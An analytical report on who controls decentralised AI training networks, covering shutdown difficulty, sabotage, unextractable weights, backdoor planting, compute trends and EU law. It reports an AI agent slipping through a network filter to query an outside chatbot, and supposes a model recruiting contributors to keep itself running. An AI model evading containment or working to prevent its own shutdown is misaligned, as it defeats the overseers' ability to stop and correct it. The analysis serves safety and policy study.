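If votes are allotted by processor, a newcomer has a majority once it adds more processors than the network already has. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 20 participants in Covenant-72B, with about 160 processors in total. A newcomer with 21 eight-processor machines would have added 168 processors and held 51% of the votes. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per machine, renting them for the whole run would have cost about $2.3 million. If votes had been allotted by accepted updates instead, 11 machines might have been enough, because the run accepted at most 20 updates per round.

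Long has a much larger network in mind. Bitcoin's miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, whereas the 350,000 H100 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. If a training network ever reached Bitcoin's size, Meta could add all those processors and get only 1.4% of the votes. In a network the size of Covenant-72B's, the same processors would give it about 99.9%. The comparison with Bitcoin also makes the proposal look better than it is, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that can't train a language model, while large companies own many of the chips that can.

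The organiser may already be the largest contributor. In Pluralis-8B, Pluralis supplied about 30% of the computing power through its machines in the first and last sections alone, and it also had machines in the other sections. If votes had been proportional to computing power, that 30% would have let Pluralis block any change that needed more than 70% approval.

A network could limit the power of large owners by giving them fewer votes per chip. For example, if votes equalled the square root of the number of chips, an owner of 100 chips would get ten votes instead of 100. But an owner who registered each chip under a different name would still get 100 votes. Such rules therefore work only if the network can detect when one owner is using many names, which is called a Sybil attack.

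Contributors could also sell their credentials. If the votes are sold with them, a rich buyer can take control without contributing any computing. If the votes stay with the original contributors, people who left long ago still govern a model they may no longer use or care about. Long leaves the details of the system to later work.

Giving participants votes in proportion to the computing power they supply would spread control only in a network that is already very large and has no dominant supplier. In today's networks, it would mostly give control to whoever can afford to rent a few dozen machines. Voters would also have little control if a separate group could change the software that counts the votes.

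### Five networks compared

INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B each had one company that held nearly all the powers. The two Bittensor projects and Psyche spread these powers more widely, but in each project a small group kept some of the most important ones. "The foundation" in the table is the Opentensor Foundation, whose three keys control upgrades to Bittensor's chain.

| | Covenant-72B (Bittensor) | Teutonic-I (Bittensor) | Consilience (Psyche) | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B |
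|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the software? | Covenant AI; the foundation for the chain | Steeves's team; the foundation for the chain | Nous Research; anyone with a key to the contract | Prime Intellect | Pluralis |
| Who sets the recipe and data? | Covenant AI | Miners, but the organisers set the design and the test | Nous Research | Prime Intellect | Pluralis |
| Who picks the validators? | Holders of large stakes | Holders of large stakes | The coordinator, at random | Prime Intellect | Pluralis, which vets participants itself |
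| Who pays or withholds rewards? | The foundation sets the formula; token traders and validators affect the amounts | The same | Unclear | Prime Intellect's validators can impose penalties | Unclear |
| Whose servers does everything pass through? | Cloudflare's | Unclear | None for training results; Solana's network for coordination | Prime Intellect's | Pluralis's |
| Who can halt the system? | The foundation, for the chain and rewards | The foundation, for the chain and rewards | The contract, if too few people take part; anyone with a key to it | Prime Intellect | Pluralis |

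## Stopping, inspecting and changing a model that has no single owner

Even a single owner can't always stop a model quickly. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training used a gap in its network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, so staff had to shut it down themselves, about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

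OpenAI also has a central system for stopping its research models. According to *Control Room*, the system halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. That speed helps only if somebody decides quickly to intervene. In September, most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert, though nobody doubted that OpenAI had the power to stop the run.

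Designers of decentralised networks aim for almost the opposite. Long wants a network that can keep training even if machines leave at any time or some participants are malicious. Such a network may also survive an attempt to shut it down.

### The no-off problem

Long regards this as the most significant long-term risk of protocol models. The argument runs as follows:

1. A split model keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold all of it.
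2. Participants earn money by staying, and a more capable model earns them more.
3. Newcomers can replace those who leave.
4. To stop the model, participants therefore have to leave almost unanimously and at about the same time, and others have to turn down the chance to join.

A model that can influence people might make this worse by persuading them to contribute more machines. Long points out that the model wouldn't need to be self-aware to do so. Its trainers might have designed it to recruit contributors, or their attempts to align it might have failed.

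The incentive to stay could grow as others leave. Suppose customers pay $32,000 a day for a model that runs on 320 machines, so each machine earns $100. If the owners of half the machines leave and the remaining machines can handle the same demand, each one earns $200. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous achieves little by withdrawing a single machine, because 319 machines can run it about as well as 320.

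Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw, but a sudden departure by fewer could be enough. Suppose the model has S stages with R copies of each, and each machine leaves with probability q, independently of the others. A stage disappears if all its copies leave, which has probability q^R. The chance that every stage survives is therefore

(1 − q^R)^S

For a model with 32 stages, this gives:

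| Share of machines leaving at once | Chance that the model survives, 10 copies per stage | Chance that the model survives, 100 copies per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 98% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

Long is about right that stopping the larger network would take near-unanimity, but the smaller one would almost certainly stop if four fifths of its machines left suddenly. If they left slowly, the remaining machines could move to whichever stages were short, as in SWARM, and the network could keep going with only 32 machines, a tenth of the original number.

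A much smaller group could stop the model by withdrawing every copy of one stage, which in the smaller network means ten machines out of 320. This would be hard to organise, because in *Unextractable Protocol Models* the network assigns places at random and doesn't reveal which stage each place belongs to. If the group succeeded and nobody had a matching backup, the damage could last, because morphing keeps changing the stages and an old copy of the missing one would no longer fit. The remaining participants could still train a replacement without changing the other stages, probably for much less than the cost of training the whole model.

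### Off switches in today's networks

None of the three premises holds very well for the networks that exist now. Pluralis could have halted Pluralis-8B by switching off its own machines, even if every contributor had stayed. Psyche doesn't rely on company machines in this way, but it has a coordinator, which Nous Research describes as "an authority for the state of the training run". Participants who lost contact with it would have to agree on a new way to assign text and exchange results.

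Staying in a training run is not especially profitable either. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* presents easy departure as an advantage, since data centres and hobbyists can leave when something better comes along. Covenant-72B attracted fewer participants than its organisers wanted, and the Opentensor Foundation could have stopped the participants' rewards by halting the blockchain, as it did in 2024. A very profitable model would give people a stronger reason to stay, but no decentralised network has one yet.

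Newcomers often need somebody's help to join. Pluralis's Authorizer could have turned everyone away, and the Psyche announcement asked people who wanted to take part to contact Nous Research. Organisers can also wind down a run by moving on to something else. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced that the network would move from its first large run to training several new models.

The no-off problem is therefore a prediction about networks that nobody has built, and it will become more serious if the builders succeed. Kryś and colleagues note that full decentralisation is a stated goal in the field. Removing each central part makes a network harder to control and harder to stop. A company contradicts itself if it promises both that nobody controls its network and that somebody could shut it down in an emergency. Anyone assessing such a network should find out which central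 parts the company plans to remove and whether it has planned another way to halt the model.

### Sabotage as an emergency brake

Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining repeatedly and submitting bad gradients until the model stopped learning. They would lose their deposits whenever a spot check caught them, so the attack would make no financial sense, but a government or a wealthy organisation might accept the cost.

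The cost depends on how often the network checks. Let q be the share of updates it checks, K the deposit for each update and r the pay. Suppose a bad update costs nothing to produce and a check always catches it. For every bad update that gets through, the saboteur loses an average of q ÷ (1 − q) deposits and collects one payment. The cost per successful bad update is therefore

qK ÷ (1 − q) − r

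With a deposit of $10,000 and pay of $120, this gives:

| Share of updates checked | Cost of each bad update that gets through |
|---|---|
| 5% | $406 |
| 50% | $9,880 |
| 99% | $989,880 |
| 100% | No bad update gets through |

The checks that protect a useful run from sabotage thus also protect a dangerous run from people who want to stop it. Long accepts this and says that if checking took little compute and became nearly perfect, the only way left to stop a run might be physical, such as disrupting communication infrastructure. Protocol models make this conflict harder to avoid, because *Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes that the network can verify participants' activations. If the checks were poor, people could still stop a run by sabotaging it, but someone might also be able to extract the model's weights.

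Today's checks are far from perfect, so sabotage could probably slow some runs, but it would be a poor way to hold back training. Networks can limit the size of each update, as Covenant-72B did, so saboteurs would have to keep supplying a large share of the updates. Participants could also resume from a checkpoint saved before the sabotage, perhaps with stricter rules on who can join.

A more basic problem is that bad gradients work only during training, because a finished model's weights no longer change. Saboteurs could send false activations instead, but these would spoil only the answers their machines helped compute, and the network could route requests around those machines. Long's main worry is a capable model that already earns money and influences people, and by that point it may be too late to derail its training.

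The brake is also available to anyone, including competitors and people who dislike the project. A deliberate off switch would be better, because its designers could decide who may use it. For example, they might let a quarter of the participants pause a run but require a majority to restart it. But those who wanted to continue might replace the software, and a small group that could pause the network at will would have considerable control over it.

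### The safety case for protocol models

Long still expects protocol models to reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, partly because they would weaken the race between companies, which gives them a reason to cut corners on safety. Long argues that developers would gain more from cooperating than from competing if a network could pool more computing power than any company owned. Governments of smaller countries could also contribute machines and own part of a leading model, so they would feel less pressure to build one themselves.

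This depends on networks becoming larger than the biggest companies. A network the size of Covenant-72B's is just another competitor. Networks would also still compete with each other, even if the contributors within each one cooperate. Long expects contributors to choose the models that promise the highest returns and to seek the lowest costs. That would discourage long safety tests, which delay contributors' income.

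Openness is a better argument. Large companies usually keep their training data and methods secret, so customers can't tell whether a model contains dangerous behaviour that someone planted or overlooked. In a protocol model, the design, the data and any changes would be public. Long concludes that this removes the whole category of risk. That goes too far, because the public record wouldn't necessarily show what each participant had done. Outsiders could search the data for poisoned text, but they would still have to test the model.

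The most convincing argument for protocol models is that they would protect safeguards from private retraining. Anyone who downloads a complete set of weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can prevent it. In a protocol model, no individual could make such a change without going through the network's governance. This would be an improvement over published weights, provided that the weights prove unextractable in real networks as well as in simulations.

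It would still leave several ways around the safeguards:

- Petals, the volunteer network for running models, lets people attach adapters that change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Long mentions them only as related work. A protocol model's network could ban adapters, but it would lose customers who want a customised model.
- Someone could use distillation to make a copy that doesn't refuse. The copy would probably be less capable, but the network would have no say over it.
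- The participants could vote to weaken the safeguards themselves. They would have a financial reason to do so if many customers wanted a less restricted model.

### Weights that nobody can inspect

*Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges that morphing prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, which rules out some safety evaluations and content controls. It could also help people run harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". This is a serious concession because the researchers who developed morphing want to build such networks.

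The proposed remedy is for participants with varied interests to jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, while the network continuously publishes measurements that outsiders can check. Testers can monitor behaviour without access to the weights by sending the model thousands of questions and recording its answers. Regular public tests could show, for example, whether the model had become more likely to help with cyberattacks.

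Testing a model's answers is a poor way to find a backdoor, because the backdoor may appear only in response to one secret phrase. Testers also need to know that customers are using the same model they tested. Prime Intellect's fingerprints can help check this for an ordinary model, but the validator needs a full copy of the weights, which nobody is supposed to have in a protocol model.

Enforcing the rules would be harder still. Ersoy and colleagues note that participants in the middle stages of a split model don't directly see the text of prompts or answers. Refusing harmful requests would therefore fall mainly to the operators of the first and last stages. If the first stage has ten copies and nine of their operators refuse a request, the network can send it to the tenth. Operators also earn money from each request they accept. The network's software could apply the same rule to everyone,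 but then the people who control the software would decide what the model may do.

Cooperating participants could recover some ability to look inside the model. Suppose researchers find a list of numbers, w, for which activations × w is large whenever the model is being deceptive. The next round of morphing multiplies the activations by T, so the test no longer works. However, participants who know T can replace w with T⁻¹ × w:

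activations × T × T⁻¹ × w = activations × w

The test then gives the same result as before. A network could update many such tests along with the weights, if its designers planned for this. Outside researchers would still depend on the participants to run the tests and report the results honestly. The researchers also couldn't freely explore the weights for unanticipated problems, as they can with a published model.

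Neither part of the remedy restores the ability to disable the model. If monitoring revealed a serious danger, the participants would still have to agree to stop.

### Who trains the model to behave safely

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Kryś and colleagues consider post-training particularly well suited to decentralised networks, because some of its methods need little communication. But organisers have often done at least part of this work themselves. Covenant AI, for example, trained the chat version of Covenant-72B without the network.

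Covenant AI could do safety training outside the network because it had all the weights. Nobody has all the weights of a protocol model, so participants would have to do its safety training inside the network, and one of them might work against the others. Ersoy and colleagues found that a single participant could plant harmful behaviour that partly survived later safety training.

Withholding the weights would make this attack harder, because the attacker used a complete copy of the original model to prepare it. This gives protocol models an advantage, but not if a network starts from a model that is already public, as INTELLECT-2 did. An attacker without the weights might still find another method.

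A company can test a finished model for months and then decide not to release it. In a network where every participant holds a full copy, the organisers can withhold the model from the public but not from the participants, who could be almost anyone if the network is permissionless. If testers had discovered a dangerous ability halfway through the Covenant-72B run, the organisers could have stopped coordinating the training, but every participant would already have had the model.

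### Four arrangements compared

The table compares who could stop, inspect or change a model in four arrangements. The last column describes a protocol model that works as intended and has no central parts.

| | Closed service | Published weights | Open network with full copies | Protocol model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt training | The owner | The developer, until release | Organisers can stop the joint run, but any participant can continue | Nearly all participants together |
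| Halt running | The owner | Nobody for private use; computing providers for large-scale use | The same as for published weights | Nearly all participants together |
| Inspect the weights | The owner and anyone it invites | Anyone | Any participant | Nobody alone; participants can cooperate on some tests |
| Correct a fault | The owner, for all customers | Anyone, but only for users who install the correction | Organisers during training; afterwards the same as for published weights | Participants, by agreement, for all customers |
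| Prevent harmful retraining | The owner, if the weights stay secret | Nobody | Nobody | Participants, if the weights stay unextractable |

**Halting training.** The owner of a closed service can stop a run without anyone else's agreement, though stopping it sometimes takes hours. A developer who plans to publish the weights can do the same, but after publication anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. When an open network's joint run stops, every participant still has a copy to continue from, though few could afford to train alone for long. Participants in a protocol model can't continue alone because none of them has all the stages. They can continue together, though, and those who object can stop them only by leaving in very large numbers or by removing a whole stage.

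**Stopping use.** A company that runs a closed service can cut off its customers, although Stan reports that large models run in many data centres and that the company may not control all of them. Once people have their own copies of the weights, nobody can reliably stop private use, whether they came from a public release or an open network. Kryś and colleagues argue that private use doesn't spread the model's abilities on a large scale, because serving many users still takes expensive, specialised computing, usually in central clusters, where governments can intervene.

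A protocol model could remove that opportunity by running for many users on scattered machines. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network might have no obvious point of intervention, and that the problem is worse for AI agents. Toth and Oprisa, who are building such technology, similarly write that governing AI through computing power works partly because that power is concentrated and easy to detect, and that decentralised training directly undermines both conditions.

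Plans for a general off switch face the same difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how far AI could spread before such a switch became infeasible. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That approach works only if some company can shut the system down.

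**Inspecting the weights.** Outsiders can examine a closed model's weights only if the owner lets them, whereas anyone can download and study published weights. Participants in an open network can study their own copies even before training ends. A protocol model is the hardest of the four to inspect because each participant sees only one stage, while the owner of a closed model can examine all of it.

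**Correcting a fault.** The owner of a closed service can replace the model for all its customers. With published weights, anyone can produce a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it. In an open network, the organisers can change the training recipe as long as participants keep applying the same updates. After that, the organisers have no more power over old copies than any other developer. A protocol model would have a clear advantage over published weights, because a correction could reach all customers, but the participants would have to agree on it first. If changes need a two-thirds majority, participants with just over a third of the votes can block an urgent repair as well as the removal of a safeguard.

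**Preventing harmful retraining.** The owner of a closed service can refuse requests to retrain the model, but loses this protection if somebody steals the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are published, and participants in an open network can retrain theirs as soon as they receive their copies. A protocol model guards against this by spreading the weights among many people, so a thief would find no complete copy on any one machine. In this respect the network could be safer even than a closed service, provided that most participants are honest and nobody controls enough machines to collect every stage.

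A protocol model therefore carries less risk of private retraining than a model with published weights, and its faults are easier to correct everywhere. But it is harder to inspect, and its large-scale use is harder to stop. Unlike with a closed service, no single company can decide to withdraw a dangerous model. This protects users from a company that abuses its power, but it also means that a responsible company couldn't withdraw the model on its own.

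Some dangers stay much the same in all four arrangements. A model that has learned harmful aims still has them when its stages are on different machines. Customers can still try to trick it into helping with a crime, and it can still make mistakes that nobody notices.

How much the differences matter depends on what the model can do. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other models people can already use. They think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the leading models and defences improve. On that basis, halting Covenant-72B would achieve very little, because anyone wanting to misuse it could download a much better model. Being unable to stop a network would matter far more if it trained a model with capabilities that people couldn't already get elsewhere.

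## Estimating how large such runs can get

A network that nobody can stop matters more if its models are close to the leading ones in capability. The amount of arithmetic used in training is a rough guide to capability, and outsiders can often estimate it. It is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

### Counting the arithmetic

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight for every token. The backward pass takes about twice as many. The total is therefore roughly

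FLOP = 6 × weights × tokens

For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³. The same sum works for the other runs:

| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience (unfinished) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
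| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B has the most weights but used the least computation, so estimating the size of a run requires the number of training tokens as well as the number of weights. For mixture-of-experts models, the estimate counts only the weights that each token passes through. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the weights would give about 6 × 10²⁵.

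A run's compute can also be estimated from its hardware. Covenant-72B used about 135 B200 chips in a typical round, each rated at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, these chips could have done 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations over 6,190 rounds of 20 minutes. The run's 4.8 × 10²³ is 21% of that, a plausible share, so the two methods agree fairly well. Epoch AI uses both methods for its database and labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

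### The gap in 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have used more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be about 2,000 times Covenant-72B's total.

The difference in speed is larger still. Covenant-72B's finished training run averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, almost 5,000 times slower than a leading data centre. In December 2025, while the model was still training, Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the data centre. That figure looks like a mistake, since it is three times what 135 B200s could do at their full rated speed.

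At that average speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take 260 years. Training for longer can't make up much of the difference, because Epoch AI considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic, and a nine-month run at that speed would be only three times the size of Covenant-72B's.

### When the two trends would meet

Decentralised runs started from almost nothing and grew quickly. Epoch AI found that they had become 600,000 times larger since 2020, which it describes as about 20-fold growth a year, while the largest runs overall grew fivefold. The gap would therefore shrink by a factor of four each year:

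years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of 1,000 gives 5.0 years. Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000, close to the one between Consilience and Grok 4. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Gap | Yearly growth, decentralised | Yearly growth, largest runs | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
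| 2,000 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.5 |
| 6,000 | 20-fold | 5-fold | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 10-fold | 5-fold | 10.0 |

The third row allows for the sixfold loss of efficiency that Epoch AI thinks 10,000 nodes might cause. The fourth uses the growth rate from spreading the 600,000-fold increase over five full years.

Even if growth continued uninterrupted, the gap would not close until mid-2031, five and a half years after December 2025. Growth is very unlikely to last that long, because after five years both kinds of run would use about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, three million times as much as Covenant-72B.

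Epoch AI sees gathering enough chips as a bigger obstacle than slow connections. It estimates that stronger compression and better scheduling would have allowed a run about 256 times the size of INTELLECT-1, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over similar connections. But the companies that own the most chips have little reason to train over the internet, because they can build data centres that train models more efficiently.

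### What a network might attract

To estimate how many machines a network could gather, Epoch AI looked at the largest volunteer project, the largest cryptocurrency and the world's stock of AI chips:

| Comparison | Resources | Size of run | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| 1% of the world's AI chips | The equivalent of 157,000 Nvidia H100s for 100 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 |
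| Bitcoin's equipment | $30 billion, enough for an AI site of about one gigawatt | 3 × 10²⁷ | 6,000 |

Volunteer computing on Folding@home peaked in early 2020, when people wanted to help find treatments for Covid-19, though Long gives a figure half as high for that March. The estimate assumes that volunteers would sustain the peak for more than three months. Even then, they would produce only one model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a single Microsoft data centre could do about 70 such runs in a similar time.

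The middle row is the least certain. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide and thought many of them might sit idle for long periods, but it didn't estimate how large a run they could support. The table assumes that a network gets 1% of them and that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Large companies own many of these chips, so a network that used them would depend on the firms it was meant to compete with.

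From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their fast growth could last three to six years. These figures are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years would be about right for fourfold growth, the rate at which the gap closes. The networks would therefore reach their size limit sooner than Epoch AI says, which strengthens its case against their catching up with the largest runs. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the time a decentralised run reached the Bitcoin figure, and would still be more than 15 times larger.

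The supply of chips is growing more slowly than either kind of run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Decentralised networks can grow 20-fold a year for a while because they use a tiny share of the world's chips, but to keep up that rate they would have to take an ever larger share from other buyers.

### Bitcoin's electricity

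Long is more optimistic, noting that Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts is about 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts of Meta's planned H100s. Long takes this as evidence that payment can bring together far more computing power than any company owns.

Long compares watts because mining doesn't use the floating-point operations that training consists of. The machines drawing those 17 gigawatts can't train models. The miners also work separately, each guessing at the answer to the same puzzle, so they don't have to exchange gigabytes of data every few minutes.

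The comparison with Bitcoin is better evidence of how much money a network could attract. Many strangers bought equipment and paid for electricity to earn Bitcoin's rewards, and people might buy AI chips for a network that paid as well. But AI chips cost much more per watt. A mining company's figures, which Epoch AI cites, imply that machines and buildings for Bitcoin cost about $2 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly $30 billion, about 15 times as much, then replacing Bitcoin's 17 gigawatts with AI chips would take around $500 billion. At the mining company's rate, people invested about $34 billion in Bitcoin's equipment, which would pay for a single large AI data centre.

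Ethereum, which Long also mentions, is a closer precedent because many of its miners used graphics cards. They too worked separately, though. When Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, the owners had spare cards, but no decentralised network used them to train a leading model.

### Could home computers do it?

The most ambitious claims are about training without any data centres. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026), who invests in the field, describes independent contributors "training frontier-scale models outside any corporate data center" and thinks they are closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Without data centres, most of the machines would have to be in homes and offices.

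On paper, about nine million top home graphics cards would match the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's computing power at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and a top home card does very roughly a sixth of the arithmetic of an H100. Gamers own far more than nine million graphics cards, though most are weaker.

Using them for training is much harder. Each participant in Covenant-72B, the largest open run, needed eight B200s, which together have well over a terabyte of fast memory. A good home card has 24 gigabytes, and the model's weights alone would fill six of those. A home connection of 200 megabits per second would also take 25 minutes to download the other participants' compressed updates, longer than the 20 minutes of training in each round.

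Splitting the model solves the problem of limited graphics card memory, but Pluralis-8B also required 80 gigabytes of memory in the host computer, which few home machines have. Newcomers also spent almost seven hours catching up before their work counted, so someone who lent a machine for eight hours each night might contribute only one hour of work a night.

The measured speed of the Pluralis-8B run can also be scaled up. The run processed 170,000 tokens per second, or about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, with roughly 100 nodes including the company's own. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take 6,600 times that speed, or nearly 700,000 such nodes working at once. Folding@home briefly had more than two million devices, but Long notes that 1.4 million of them were ordinary processors, which are far too slow for this. That leaves about 600,000. To equal a model from 2025, a home network would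 need more graphics cards than the most popular volunteer project ever attracted, all of them good ones, and would have to keep them for over three months. Nobody has tested whether a split model can train across anything like that many machines.

### Growth since March 2026

Brukhman was right about growth up to the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's trend is accurate. That growth has not continued in the runs whose training compute can be estimated. At 20-fold growth a year, the record would rise from 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2026 to about 4.5 × 10²⁴ by December. Pluralis-8B used one-eighteenth of the compute of Covenant-72B, and Pluralis-13B used about one-hundredth.

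These runs had other aims. Pluralis was testing whether consumer hardware could train a split model, which is harder than training full copies on data-centre machines. Covenant AI left its network a month after setting the record.

The slowdown may have begun earlier, however. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months before. That is less than fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth in the largest training runs overall. Most of the 600,000-fold increase came before that period, when a start-up could set a record by renting a few dozen good machines. Another thousandfold increase would take far more money and participants.

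The training compute of Teutonic-I, which came out in August, is hard to estimate because its organisers don't give a token count. With 8.6 billion parameters, it would have needed more than 9 trillion tokens to equal Covenant-72B's compute. Its 110-billion-parameter successor, Teutonic-II, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if miners train it on 20 tokens per parameter, which is three times the record but still below the trend. At the same ratio, the trillion-parameter model that Steeves had announced would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

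### Leading models from smaller runs

A network may not need to match the largest runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. They include some that were the most capable of their time. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

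A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 200 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, so a network growing 20-fold a year from March 2026 could complete one around the end of 2027. This supports the optimists' case considerably more than a comparison with Grok 4 does. Such a run would take about five times as much computation as Epoch AI's Folding@home comparison implies, but only a thirtieth as much as its Bitcoin comparison implies.

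Even with the same amount of computation, a decentralised network wouldn't necessarily match a large company's model. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid improvements in algorithms, and adds that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A network would have to discover those improvements itself or wait for them to become public. Covenant-72B's participants supplied computing for one training recipe, whereas a large company can try thousands before choosing one. Apart from these disadvantages, decentralised training seems to get fairly ordinary results for the computation it uses, judging by INTELLECT-1. Epoch AI rates that model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period that took a similar amount of computation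 to train.

Brukhman also writes that roughly 80% of American AI start-ups build on China's open models, and that the developers of those models face a structural economic problem that decentralised training could solve. Long described one such problem in 2024, which is that a company can't keep spending hundreds of millions of dollars on models it gives away. A network could share the cost among many contributors, but they would also want to be paid, and paying them again depends on keeping the weights unextractable.

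Vance-Law and Bligen make a more modest defence in their survey for the Decentralization Research Center, which is based partly on 36 interviews. Although frontier-scale training remains concentrated, they found that the alternatives they studied don't depend on matching the frontier. Epoch AI similarly expects that, as chips and training methods improve, networks will produce useful open models that aren't very far behind the frontier. Such models would be enough for people who want a capable model they can run themselves, but not enough to support Long's argument that pooling can weaken the race between companies.

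## Applying laws written for a single developer

The size of a training run also affects which legal obligations apply. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all regulate large AI models, and each places the duties on whoever provides or develops the model. Those duties are easy to assign when one company does everything. Covenant-72B is a good test of how the laws apply to shared development, because a company, a blockchain foundation, validators and dozens of contributors all took part.

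### The European definition of a provider

The EU's AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose AI model as a person or body that develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Giving the model away also counts as placing it on the market, if the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity. The provider can be based anywhere.

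The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission, which enforces these rules, interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines use two compute thresholds:

- A model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train normally counts as general-purpose.
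- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also put a smaller model in this class if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists providers' duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The last duty would be hard to fulfil if the infrastructure consisted of strangers' computers.

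Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, they must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

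Under the guidelines, if a consortium has various people develop a model for it and then releases the model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, but in some cases it may be the consortium itself.

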